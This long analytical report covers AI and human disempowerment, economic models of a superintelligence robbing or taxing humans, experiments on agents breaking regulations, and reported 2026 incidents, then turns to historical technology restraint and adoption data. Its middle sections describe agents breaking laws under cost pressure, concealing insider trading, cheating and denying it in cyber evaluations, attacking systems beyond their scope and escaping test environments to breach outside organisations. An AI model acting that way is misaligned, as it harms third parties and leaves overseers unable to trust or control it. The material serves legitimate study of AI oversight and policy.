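Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks people would resist this loss of control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the danger. For example, Kulveit and colleagues describe firms that lobby for weaker rules but say little about the unions, parties and movements that might resist. Jedlička thinks such resistance makes a smooth decline into powerlessness unlikely.

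He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recent resistance includes hunger strikes against AI development and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded limits on AI. Many workers now under threat are highly skilled and may organise better than the Luddites did. Forecasts of disempowerment could also prove wrong because they frighten people into preventing it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a change in society, caused by the expected arrival of superhuman AI, that is large enough to redirect AI's development, perhaps before such AI exists.

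He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's government tightly controls its economy, so both may respond to job losses differently from the United States. This weakens the claim that disempowerment would be global. But the pressure between states would remain, because a country that protects its workers still has to trade with the others and defend itself against them.

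Carvalho's history gives Jedlička some support. In his account, industrialisation caused such upheaval that every advanced economy built a welfare state to avert socialist revolution. The Luddites were less successful. They revolted midway through a period, from about 1790 to 1830, when British output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. According to Irwin and colleagues, the weavers lacked the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Workers eventually found jobs in the factories that had replaced the old trades, and factory owners needed them.

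That need might not return with AI. In a 2022 passage quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned that workers "lose economic and political bargaining power" as machines become better substitutes for them. For example, a writers' strike doesn't hurt a studio that can generate its scripts with AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the police and the army, which may also make violent resistance harder. Jedlička acknowledges this argument and concedes that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order for decades.

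But bargaining power need not decline steadily. The growth models suggest that people who do the last essential tasks can be very well paid, and these people could still halt production by striking. They lose this power when AI learns those tasks too. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified trajectory in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might therefore be best able to resist while they are doing well and see little reason to. Jedlička's backlash would have to start from fear of what was coming, because one that began only after mass unemployment could come too late.

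A small group might also use AI to seize a government long before most people lost their jobs. If the economy still depended on human workers, they could refuse to work, which would make the country harder to rule after the coup but would not stop it immediately. The plotters would need fewer accomplices if machines already did the work of soldiers and police. A rule that keeps humans in those jobs would barely slow economic growth, but a government that was losing a war might abandon it within weeks.

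## Would AI systems keep to human law? Models, experiments and incidents

A licence or a property right constrains an AI system only if the system obeys it or somebody can force it to. Nobody could force a system much stronger than the police and the army, so it would obey only if it had its own reasons to. Some economists think it would obey out of self-interest. Others have tested how existing AI agents behave when a rule gets in the way of their task.

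### When theft pays better than trade

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a superintelligent AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. Humans own the zinc, so the AI can buy or steal it.

In the simplest version, the AI gains more from theft than from trade unless humans punish it, perhaps by cutting off its electricity or computing power. Humans will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft. They would therefore tolerate some small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would be too expensive.

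Thompson then takes away the humans' advantages one at a time. If no government can punish the AI, people may still be able to move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less, which gives the local AI a reason to take only part of what they produce. If a single AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave, it still loses future income when it ruins the people who produce the zinc. It may promise to keep to a fixed tax, as some human rulers have done, because people who trust the promise will produce more.

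On this account, the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape from it, and the AI is short-sighted.

An invented example shows how much patience the AI needs. Suppose people produce 100 units a year. The AI can take 40 units every year, or take all 100 once, after which people produce nothing more for it. Write *δ* for the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's. Taking 40 units every year is better if

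40 / (1 − *δ*) > 100,

which means that *δ* must be greater than 0.6. An AI that values next year's income at more than 60 percent of this year's will therefore tax people instead of robbing them. If people went on producing 20 units a year after the robbery, and the AI took those as well, it would have to be more patient, with a *δ* above 0.75.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient, because it would have no natural lifespan. He therefore criticises proposals to build AI systems that care only about the near future. Some safety researchers think such systems would be less likely to seek power or resist being switched off. But if one became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to leave people anything.

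Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay for zinc, because it cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced yet. If people produce only what they need to survive, the AI has to pay in advance for anything more.

### Where patience stops helping

Some of these protections are weaker than they look. In the version with rival AIs, a short-sighted AI still takes everything in the first year, and people flee only afterwards. If they survived that year, the harm would be terrible but not a permanent catastrophe.

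A patient AI might also prefer to take everything at once if it could invest what it stole. Suppose it could double its resources every year by building its own mines and factories. One unit next year would then be worth only half a unit now, however long the AI expected to exist, and robbery would be better than the tax of 40 units. Robbery and taxation are equally good at a return of 67 percent a year. At 30 percent, the growth rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, taxing people would still be better.

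People also use land and energy that the AI might want. Suppose the AI could take all 100 units in the first year and spend them on machines. From the second year on, these machines would earn 60 units a year from the land and energy that people had been using. The table gives the total value of each plan to the AI.

| Value of next year's income relative to this year's | Rob people once | Tax them 40 units a year | Replace them with machines |
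|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 65% | 100 | 114 | 111 |
| 90% | 100 | 400 | 540 |

Taxing people is the AI's best plan only if it values next year's income at between 60 and 67 percent of this year's. An AI less patient than this robs people, while a more patient one replaces them. If the machines earned less than 40 units a year, even the most patient AI would prefer to tax people.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is unclear what they could offer an AI that already has everything it needs.

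His model also counts as successes some outcomes that many people would call existential catastrophes. When a single AI rules everywhere, people in the model have no choices left, and Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them. It would feed and educate them if that made them more productive, but they would have permanently lost control of their future.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson assumes that human work would remain useful to a superintelligent AI. He argues that even if the AI could produce zinc more efficiently than people, it would do better to leave zinc production to them and use its processing power for something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain why a country gains from trading with another that is worse at producing everything.

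Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it would save humanity. In his example, the imaginary country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

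The calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers exist and leaves out the cost of keeping them alive. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay, and some were slaughtered for glue. A forum post about this passage, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, also argues that comparative advantage does not protect them. Yudkowsky similarly argues that Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but could gain more by taking their land if they valued it more than the inhabitants' labour.

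He applies this to sunlight. A superintelligence that collected all the Sun's energy would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving Earth its share, about the same fraction as $77 out of $170 billion. But rich people don't hand over $77 for things they don't want, and people on Earth could not get the sunlight through trade either if the superintelligence could produce more with it than they could.

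In the example with the machines, Thompson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the AI would earn more by replacing people than by taxing them. Replacing them might earn it less for some time, because it would still need people to run its power stations. Its processors might also be so scarce that it left much other work to humans. But it could build simple machines to mine zinc without using its best processors, and people would be safe only as long as they cost less to keep than the machines.

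Keeping people alive would take little energy in absolute terms. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. Yudkowsky notes that this is a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might be willing to provide that much, but it would do so because of its values rather than for trade.

### Law instead of shared values

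The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of future robots and too little about law. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he attributes the fear of robots with different values to an ancient fear of strangers. Over the past few thousand years, people have learned to use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with others very unlike them. Robots would have to be similar enough to humans to use these methods, but they would not have to want the same things.

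Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to sell but can live well there if the locals respect property, whatever their other values. He hopes the robots will use the same law among themselves as they use with humans, which would give them some reason not to undermine it by robbing people.

But a society can have strict property law and still exclude some people from its protection. European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there, and robots could treat humans the same way. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that an AI that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better for them than one they had to trade with. That seems right, but the case for relying on law is strongest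 if developers don't know how to build such an AI.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Without such rights, a misaligned AI system gains little from peaceful behaviour, because its developer can keep everything the system produces and can retrain it or switch it off at any time.

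Suppose such a system has a 10 percent chance of seizing power and achieving everything it wants, and achieves nothing if it fails. If it also achieves nothing by staying peaceful, it has a reason to try. But if it could earn and keep enough to achieve a fifth of its goals, it would do better to stay peaceful until its chance of success rose above 20 percent. Property rights would therefore work best with systems that are too weak to be confident of seizing power. They could also make gradual disempowerment worse by letting AI systems accumulate wealth. Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI.

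The law already applies to what AI agents do, in the practical sense that they can obey or break it without being legal persons. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a founder whose AI agents run a business without supervision. If one of them collects data from websites, it can respect or violate their terms of use. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and others have proposed building "law-following" agents, which would refuse to break important laws even when their owners told them to.

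### Rules that cost money

Existing agents would often fail that standard. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company that had told them to keep costs down. Each model had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, while the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took a week.

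The instructions also mentioned a state regulation on purchases over $1,000. Okamoto and colleagues combined three wordings of it with four levels of enforcement and ran each combination 25 times. When the regulation plainly required a certified supplier and nobody mentioned a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

Over all combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best. These averages make the models look less law-abiding than they were, because in one of the three wordings the models were told that certification was not mandatory. The plain wording better tests whether a model obeys the law.

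Even with that wording, a small fine could reduce compliance. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when nobody mentioned a fine, but in only 34 percent of runs when its instructions described a fine of $2,400 as possible but unlikely. The certificate cost $2,400 more, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. When the fine was large and likely, the model again complied every time. Five of the twelve models complied in every run even when the fine was small.

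News of a punishment had the opposite effect on some models. Under a vaguer wording that announced the regulation without ordering anyone to follow it, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 percent of runs when the fine was small, and in 92 percent when it also learned that another company had been fined. Thompson's model predicts this kind of response to credible sanctions, but in much more capable systems.

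In all these runs, nobody asked the models to break the rule. Other runs added pressure from people in the company. With the vaguer wording, a manager's general permission to use any supplier cut compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. An employee merely complaining about a deadline could lower compliance even more, to 9 percent or less in every model when the fine was small. When Okamoto and colleagues added an instruction to obey all laws regardless of what the user wanted, only one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, returned to full compliance.

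The models seldom concealed what they were doing. In 96 percent of 6,743 breaches, their stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so a supervisor who read that reasoning could have noticed the problem. The models often corrected themselves when simply asked to check their answers again.

Concealment did occur in an earlier experiment that Okamoto and colleagues cite. GPT-4, working as a stock trader under pressure from its manager to perform better, traded illegally on inside information and then hid its reasons from the manager. Explicit prohibitions made such deception rarer but did not end it. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), which tests AI agents against American copyright law, also reports that they tend to put the task before legal limits.

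The results are weak evidence about whether AI systems would try to seize power, because the task was buying toner and most of the twelve models were cheaper systems rather than the most advanced ones. They are more relevant to rules about how AI is used. A company can't rely on its AI agents to follow a regulation just because their instructions mention it. The regulation will work better if the company is liable and therefore checks what its agents do.

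### Attacks outside the permitted targets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests more advanced models, including their ability to attack computer systems. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all its evaluations of this ability. It counted an action as cheating if the model went outside its permitted scope, or did something explicitly forbidden, to complete the task. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Models often did not admit to cheating when AISI questioned them afterwards.

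AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with no access to live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside its permitted targets in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still made such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly.

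These breaches were unprompted, since AISI had not asked the models to attack anything outside the limits of their task. Some of Astra's cases are less clear. Unlike the two older models, it often requested permission first, and it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Such a reply would hardly entitle a human contractor to attack a stranger's software, but the ambiguity may have raised Astra's breach rate.

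In its own evaluations, however, OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, and much less likely to take unauthorised or destructive actions while browsing or doing office work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such findings, but they are compatible with AISI's. A model can behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse in a difficult security task where attacking outsiders would help it succeed.

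For its test, AISI had switched off Astra's classifiers, the filters meant to block attacks. Testing without filters can show what a model is able and inclined to do, and it allows a fair comparison between models. It cannot show whether the filters would work, or how often the released product, which has them on, would do the same.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, because a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. It might break more rules because no real person can get hurt, or fewer because it expects somebody to be watching.

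Tests of this kind can also overestimate or underestimate ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which two models, again without their safeguards, broke into a simulated company network. The network was small, with no real users and no security team to respond, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the models might have been more successful with a larger budget or help from a person.

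Results obtained without safeguards probably exaggerate the danger when ordinary customers use a model. They are more informative about a stolen model, since the thief can run it without filters. They may also be more informative about internal use if a laboratory's staff work with a new model before its safeguards are complete.

### The incidents of 2026

Agents have also crossed limits outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack after the safeguards on advanced American models hindered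 its analysis.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. A configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

AISI itself had an incident between 25 and 28 July. It was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. Its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, lists 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. None of them succeeded, and AISI knows of no real harm. If each case came from a different run, about 16 percent of the runs were affected.

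AISI was unsure how far the models had recognised that they were dealing with real people. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but did not say which uses of the internet were allowed. AISI considers this omission a possible cause. So the agents crossed a limit that AISI had intended, but that limit was less clear than the one in the later simulation with Astra.

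In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Help Net Security, the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

Developers paused some training and testing after the summer's incidents by their own choice, not as a legal penalty. In September, US senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. The Senate can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot fine a company.

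A person who broke into the same systems could face prosecution. But the main computer-crime laws in the United States and Australia require intent, and it is hard to prove that a company intended a break-in by an agent that had escaped from its test. The agent is not a legal person. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that holding people liable for what autonomous agents do is also difficult.

In Thompson's model, the AI obeys because humans would punish the AI itself. Existing law can punish only the people and companies behind an agent. Punishing them could still work if it led developers to train their agents better and watch them more closely. But developers would have to notice when an agent broke the rules, and OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents only after the victim made it public.

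## The historical record: technologies that law and custom slowed

Existing law can punish only the people and companies behind an AI system, so it matters how people and companies have behaved when rules kept them from a valuable technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers situations in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group had investigated by late 2023: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering (cooling the climate on purpose).

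AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits and cost about a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have effectively prevented research on it.

The table compares six restrictions, most of which AI Impacts has not studied in depth.

| Restricted activity | Means | Duration | Who gained from a breach | How breaches came to light | What ended or loosened it |
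|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building nuclear reactors in the US | safety rules that grew stricter and kept changing | 1978 to 2013 | electricity companies | building sites are visible | subsidies, demand for electricity |
| Growing genetically modified crops in the EU | slow approvals, national bans | since 1998 | farmers, seed companies | tests of seeds and crops | a 2025 deal on gene-edited plants |
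| Supersonic flight over US land | federal ban | from 1973 | airlines, aircraft makers | sonic booms | a 2025 presidential order to repeal it |
| Biological weapons | treaty without inspections | since 1975 | armed forces | an accident, defectors | still in force |
| Births from gene-edited embryos | national laws, research ethics | since the 1990s | ambitious scientists, some parents | a journalist | still in force |
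| Exporting machinery and skilled workers from England | export and emigration bans | 18th century to 1843 | emigrants, smugglers, foreign manufacturers | customs searches | repeal after widespread smuggling |

### Reactors, crops and aircraft

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to provide more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has provided only about a fifth since the late 1980s (AI Impacts, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*). No law banned new reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, reactors from the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. Between 1978 and 2013, no company began building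 a US reactor that it later finished.

AI Impacts estimates that the US would save $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 premature deaths if better rules had made reactors cheap enough to replace coal for another fifth of its electricity. Most of the health benefit would have gone to people near coal plants, so electricity companies had less reason to fight the existing rules than these totals suggest.

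The rules also slowed improvements in the technology. Costs usually fall fairly predictably as an industry builds more units, and nuclear costs did so until about 1970. After that, engineers built few plants and tried few new designs, so they had less chance to learn how to build cheaply and safely. Even countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970.

This is good evidence that a use rule can slow development, but AI Impacts is very uncertain whether the effect would carry over to dangerous AI. Engineers learn to build reactors mainly by building them for customers, whereas an AI laboratory can learn a lot from its own experiments.

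Restraint also varied by country. France produces about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett uses Germany to show how a temporary measure can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government suspended nuclear power for three months. The suspension became a complete phase-out, and the last plants closed in April 2023. Nuclear power has regained support elsewhere. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy electricity for its data centres from a reactor due to reopen at Three Mile Island.

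The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 2006. Since 2015, however, member states have been able to ban farmers from growing even approved crops. European farmers grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. EU rules also made Romanian farmers give up the modified soya they had been growing before their country joined in 2007.

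Europe's restraint kept genetically modified crops out of its fields but did not stop their development. European livestock still eat imported modified soya, and farmers elsewhere plant modified crops on about 200 million hectares. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the EU's rules on genetically modified crops.

The 1973 US ban on supersonic flight was hard to break unnoticed, because everyone under the flight path would have heard the sonic boom. In 1964 the government had tested public tolerance of sonic booms by producing more than 1,200 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so it gave manufacturers little reason to develop quieter supersonic aircraft. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the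 aviation regulator to repeal it.

### Secret laboratories and smuggled machines

The treaty against biological weapons has been in force since 1975, and no country openly has a programme to make them. But the treaty does not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in an organisation that officially made civilian medicines.

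In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but learned its scale only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. So a state broke a treaty on weapons of mass destruction for almost twenty years, and even a fatal accident did not give other governments proof.

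Editing the genes of human embryos to start a pregnancy is illegal or against official guidelines in more than 70 countries. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway. In November 2018 a journalist found his clinical trial in a public register, but the mother had already given birth to twins. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment outside his project.

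Secrecy was less useful to He than to the Soviet army because he wanted recognition, so he had to publish. Editing embryos also had little practical benefit, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. This may be changing, as an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025 for research on editing embryos.

England tried to keep existing technology from spreading to other countries. From 1719 the law prohibited skilled workers from taking their trades abroad, and later laws banned exports of textile machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu, citing the historian David Jeremy, report that people regularly smuggled machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s. Some emigrants reproduced the technology from memory, including Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, sailed to America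 in 1789 and rebuilt the mill's spinning machines in Rhode Island. Parliament let workers leave freely from 1824 and repealed the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

Slater's machines started running about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented the originals in England. It is unclear how much of this delay the bans caused, because America also had few mechanics and little money for factories. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of the technology.

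AI Impacts argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to prevent others from copying it. Innovation tends to depend on a few cities with the right people, money and laws, and a cluster crushed by regulation usually doesn't move abroad. Copying requires much less, because the copier knows that the technology works and can study the design. Restrictions on training new AI models aim to prevent invention. Controls on chip exports are closer to England's bans, which aimed to prevent copying, though a modern chip factory is far harder to reproduce from memory than a spinning machine.

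### Covid vaccines: did an emergency dissolve the rules?

A pandemic that kills thousands of people a day is a strong reason to abandon slow procedures. The table shows how long each step took for Moderna's vaccine in 2020.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the virus's genetic sequence to a vaccine design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| From the design to the first volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
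| From the first volunteer to the start of the final trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| From the start of the final trial to the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| From the application to emergency authorisation in the US | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

The whole process took 342 days. Earlier vaccines had usually taken around ten years, and the fastest, for mumps, took about four. Governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies prepared each trial while the previous one was still running, and regulators prioritized the applications.

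Regulators still required the final trial, which had about 30,000 volunteers in Moderna's case, and wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose. Researchers did not replace the trial with a challenge trial, in which they would have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the virus. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers had run at least 60 such trials with other diseases between 1970 and 2018, but ran the first for Covid only after regulators had authorised several vaccines.

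The emergency removed delays that money and better scheduling could fix, but the demand for proof and the ethical limits mostly remained. AI Impacts suggests this is partly because people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something good.

Russia and China relaxed their rules further and approved vaccines before the final trials ended. AI Impacts describes these vaccines as less effective than the Western ones. That is debatable for the Russian vaccine. A published trial later reported about 92 percent efficacy, although some scientists questioned the data.

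Moderna's vaccine timeline supports Yudkowsky's claim that design is no longer the slow step. An AI system that designed the vaccine in an hour instead of two days would have shortened the process by little more than half a percent. He calls the rest "bureaucratic time", which is less accurate, because the regulator's review took only 18 days. The final trial took months largely because enough volunteers had to fall ill before researchers could compare the vaccine with a placebo. The two-day design also relied on years of earlier research into related viruses.

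### When restraint lasted

Four conditions seem to have helped: few producers, visible facilities, little advantage for anyone who broke the rules, and strong moral aversion. None was always necessary. Many fertility clinics could attempt to edit an embryo, for example, but moral aversion and the small benefit have so far been enough to prevent it almost everywhere.

Few companies produce advanced AI. Five American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train most of the leading models, and a handful of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, are somewhat behind. Parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a government that can supervise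 these few companies may not be able to supervise everyone who has a copy of their models.

The facilities are also easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) puts the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is harder to see what happens inside. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. The Soviet biological weapons programme could be concealed in the same way, because much of the equipment for growing anthrax is also used to make vaccines. Inspectors would therefore need access to the computers or their records, not just satellite photographs.

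AI probably fails the third condition. A comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that the economic benefits of AI are much easier to obtain than those of nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy a model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Governments may also expect a military advantage. AI Impacts had already countered that politicians don't know whether the promised benefits are real, since every new technology comes with similar hype. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI companies now have large revenues.

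States can show restraint even when a technology offers a large advantage. They abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, according to *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. But many of these states had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and it is unclear what comparable protection a country could receive for giving up advanced AI.

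Moral aversion to AI is much weaker than aversion to germ warfare, and hundreds of millions of people use AI products. A taboo among climate scientists held back geoengineering research for decades while the field was small. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI researchers are unlikely to impose a similar taboo, because their field already has a huge body of research and many people have built careers on it.

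A disaster could increase aversion to a technology. *Efficacy of AI Activism* counts such "warning shots" among the reasons earlier protest movements succeeded. But the public's reaction is hard to steer. Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, but many people took it as an argument against all reactors. If an AI accident in a hospital led people to reject medical AI, that would do little to reduce the risk from a dangerous model in a laboratory.

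Maas also concludes that several conditions that supported past restraint are absent or weaker for AI. Developers of abandoned technologies often faced long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each intermediate model. He still thinks legal scholars should study restraint as a backup strategy.

### Does a delay count as success?

Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* claims that bans can only postpone a technology, and that humanity will eventually develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. It discusses human cloning and American nuclear power as apparent counterexamples but argues that people have much less control over technology than these cases suggest. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has an interest in this conclusion. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies that people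 can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

Even if Mechanize is right, a delay may be very valuable. AI Impacts finds that most of the historical pauses lasted about 50 years. This is weak evidence about whether a pause could last 1,000 years, but safety researchers could do a lot in 50, and the earlier example of a useful delay covered only two.

In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, doubts that anyone has ever contained a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy. Most of the cases above involve much narrower technologies. Nuclear physics has many uses, however, and governments have allowed some, such as medical scans, and given up others, such as digging canals with nuclear explosions. Restraint could similarly apply only to the most dangerous AI models, provided that regulators can tell which models are dangerous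 before anyone trains them.

### How far the comparison holds

AI Impacts set out to find cases of restraint, so its list cannot show how often restraint works. Maas has collected about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. Stopping 160 technologies would be an encouraging record if people had seriously tried to stop 300, but a poor one if they had tried to stop 3,000, and nobody has counted the attempts. Maas thinks the usual bias is to underestimate restraint, because people remember the weapons that states built better than the plans they dropped. Both biases are plausible, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

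Some of the technologies might have failed even without any rules. Airlines bought only 14 Concordes, although the plane was free to fly over the Atlantic. AI Impacts calculates that replacing American gas plants with nuclear ones would bring little direct financial benefit even under better regulation. Maas's list includes the electric car, which lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century. He cites an association of petrol engines with masculinity and touring, but the batteries of the time also stored far too little energy for long journeys. If a technology declined because it was worse, its decline doesn't show how well people resist temptation.

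AI also leaves less room for failure. The harm from nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of power plants, so a rule that prevents most construction prevents most of the harm. But a single AI system might cause a catastrophe. If ten developers each independently have a 2 percent chance per year of breaking a crucial rule, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 18 percent per year. The same compliance rate would prevent almost all the harm from an ordinary pollutant.

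No technology in the table could evade enforcement by itself. Anthrax spores can drift out of a laboratory and modified pollen can blow into a neighbour's field, but neither can detect enforcement and act to avoid it. The English machines reached America only because people like Slater decided to take them there. A sufficiently capable AI system could copy itself to a foreign server without a person smuggling it out.

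## Adoption data: where rules and habits hold AI back, and where they do not

Most of the historical restrictions came from governments. But AI also spreads slowly where no law restricts it, so measuring how much rules slow adoption requires separating their effect from the effects of costs, habits and flaws in the models.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks about 1.2 million businesses, in rotating groups, whether they used AI in any of their business functions in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026. An analysis of the bureau's data by the office-rental company WeWork, included in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, found that the share rose from 17.7 percent in January to 21.7 percent in July.

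Figures from before November 2025 are lower partly because until then the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot only to draft emails would have answered no under the old wording but yes under the new one.

Firms seem to predict their own adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, around 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the months up to May 2026, firms foresaw steady growth rather than a sudden jump, with 20 to 23 percent expecting to be using AI six months later.

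Most firms are small, so a count of firms makes AI look rarer than it is for the typical worker. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to a more detailed set of questions that the bureau asked in the winter of 2025–26. About 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used it. But 57 percent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Only about one business in ten responded, and those that did may differ from the rest.

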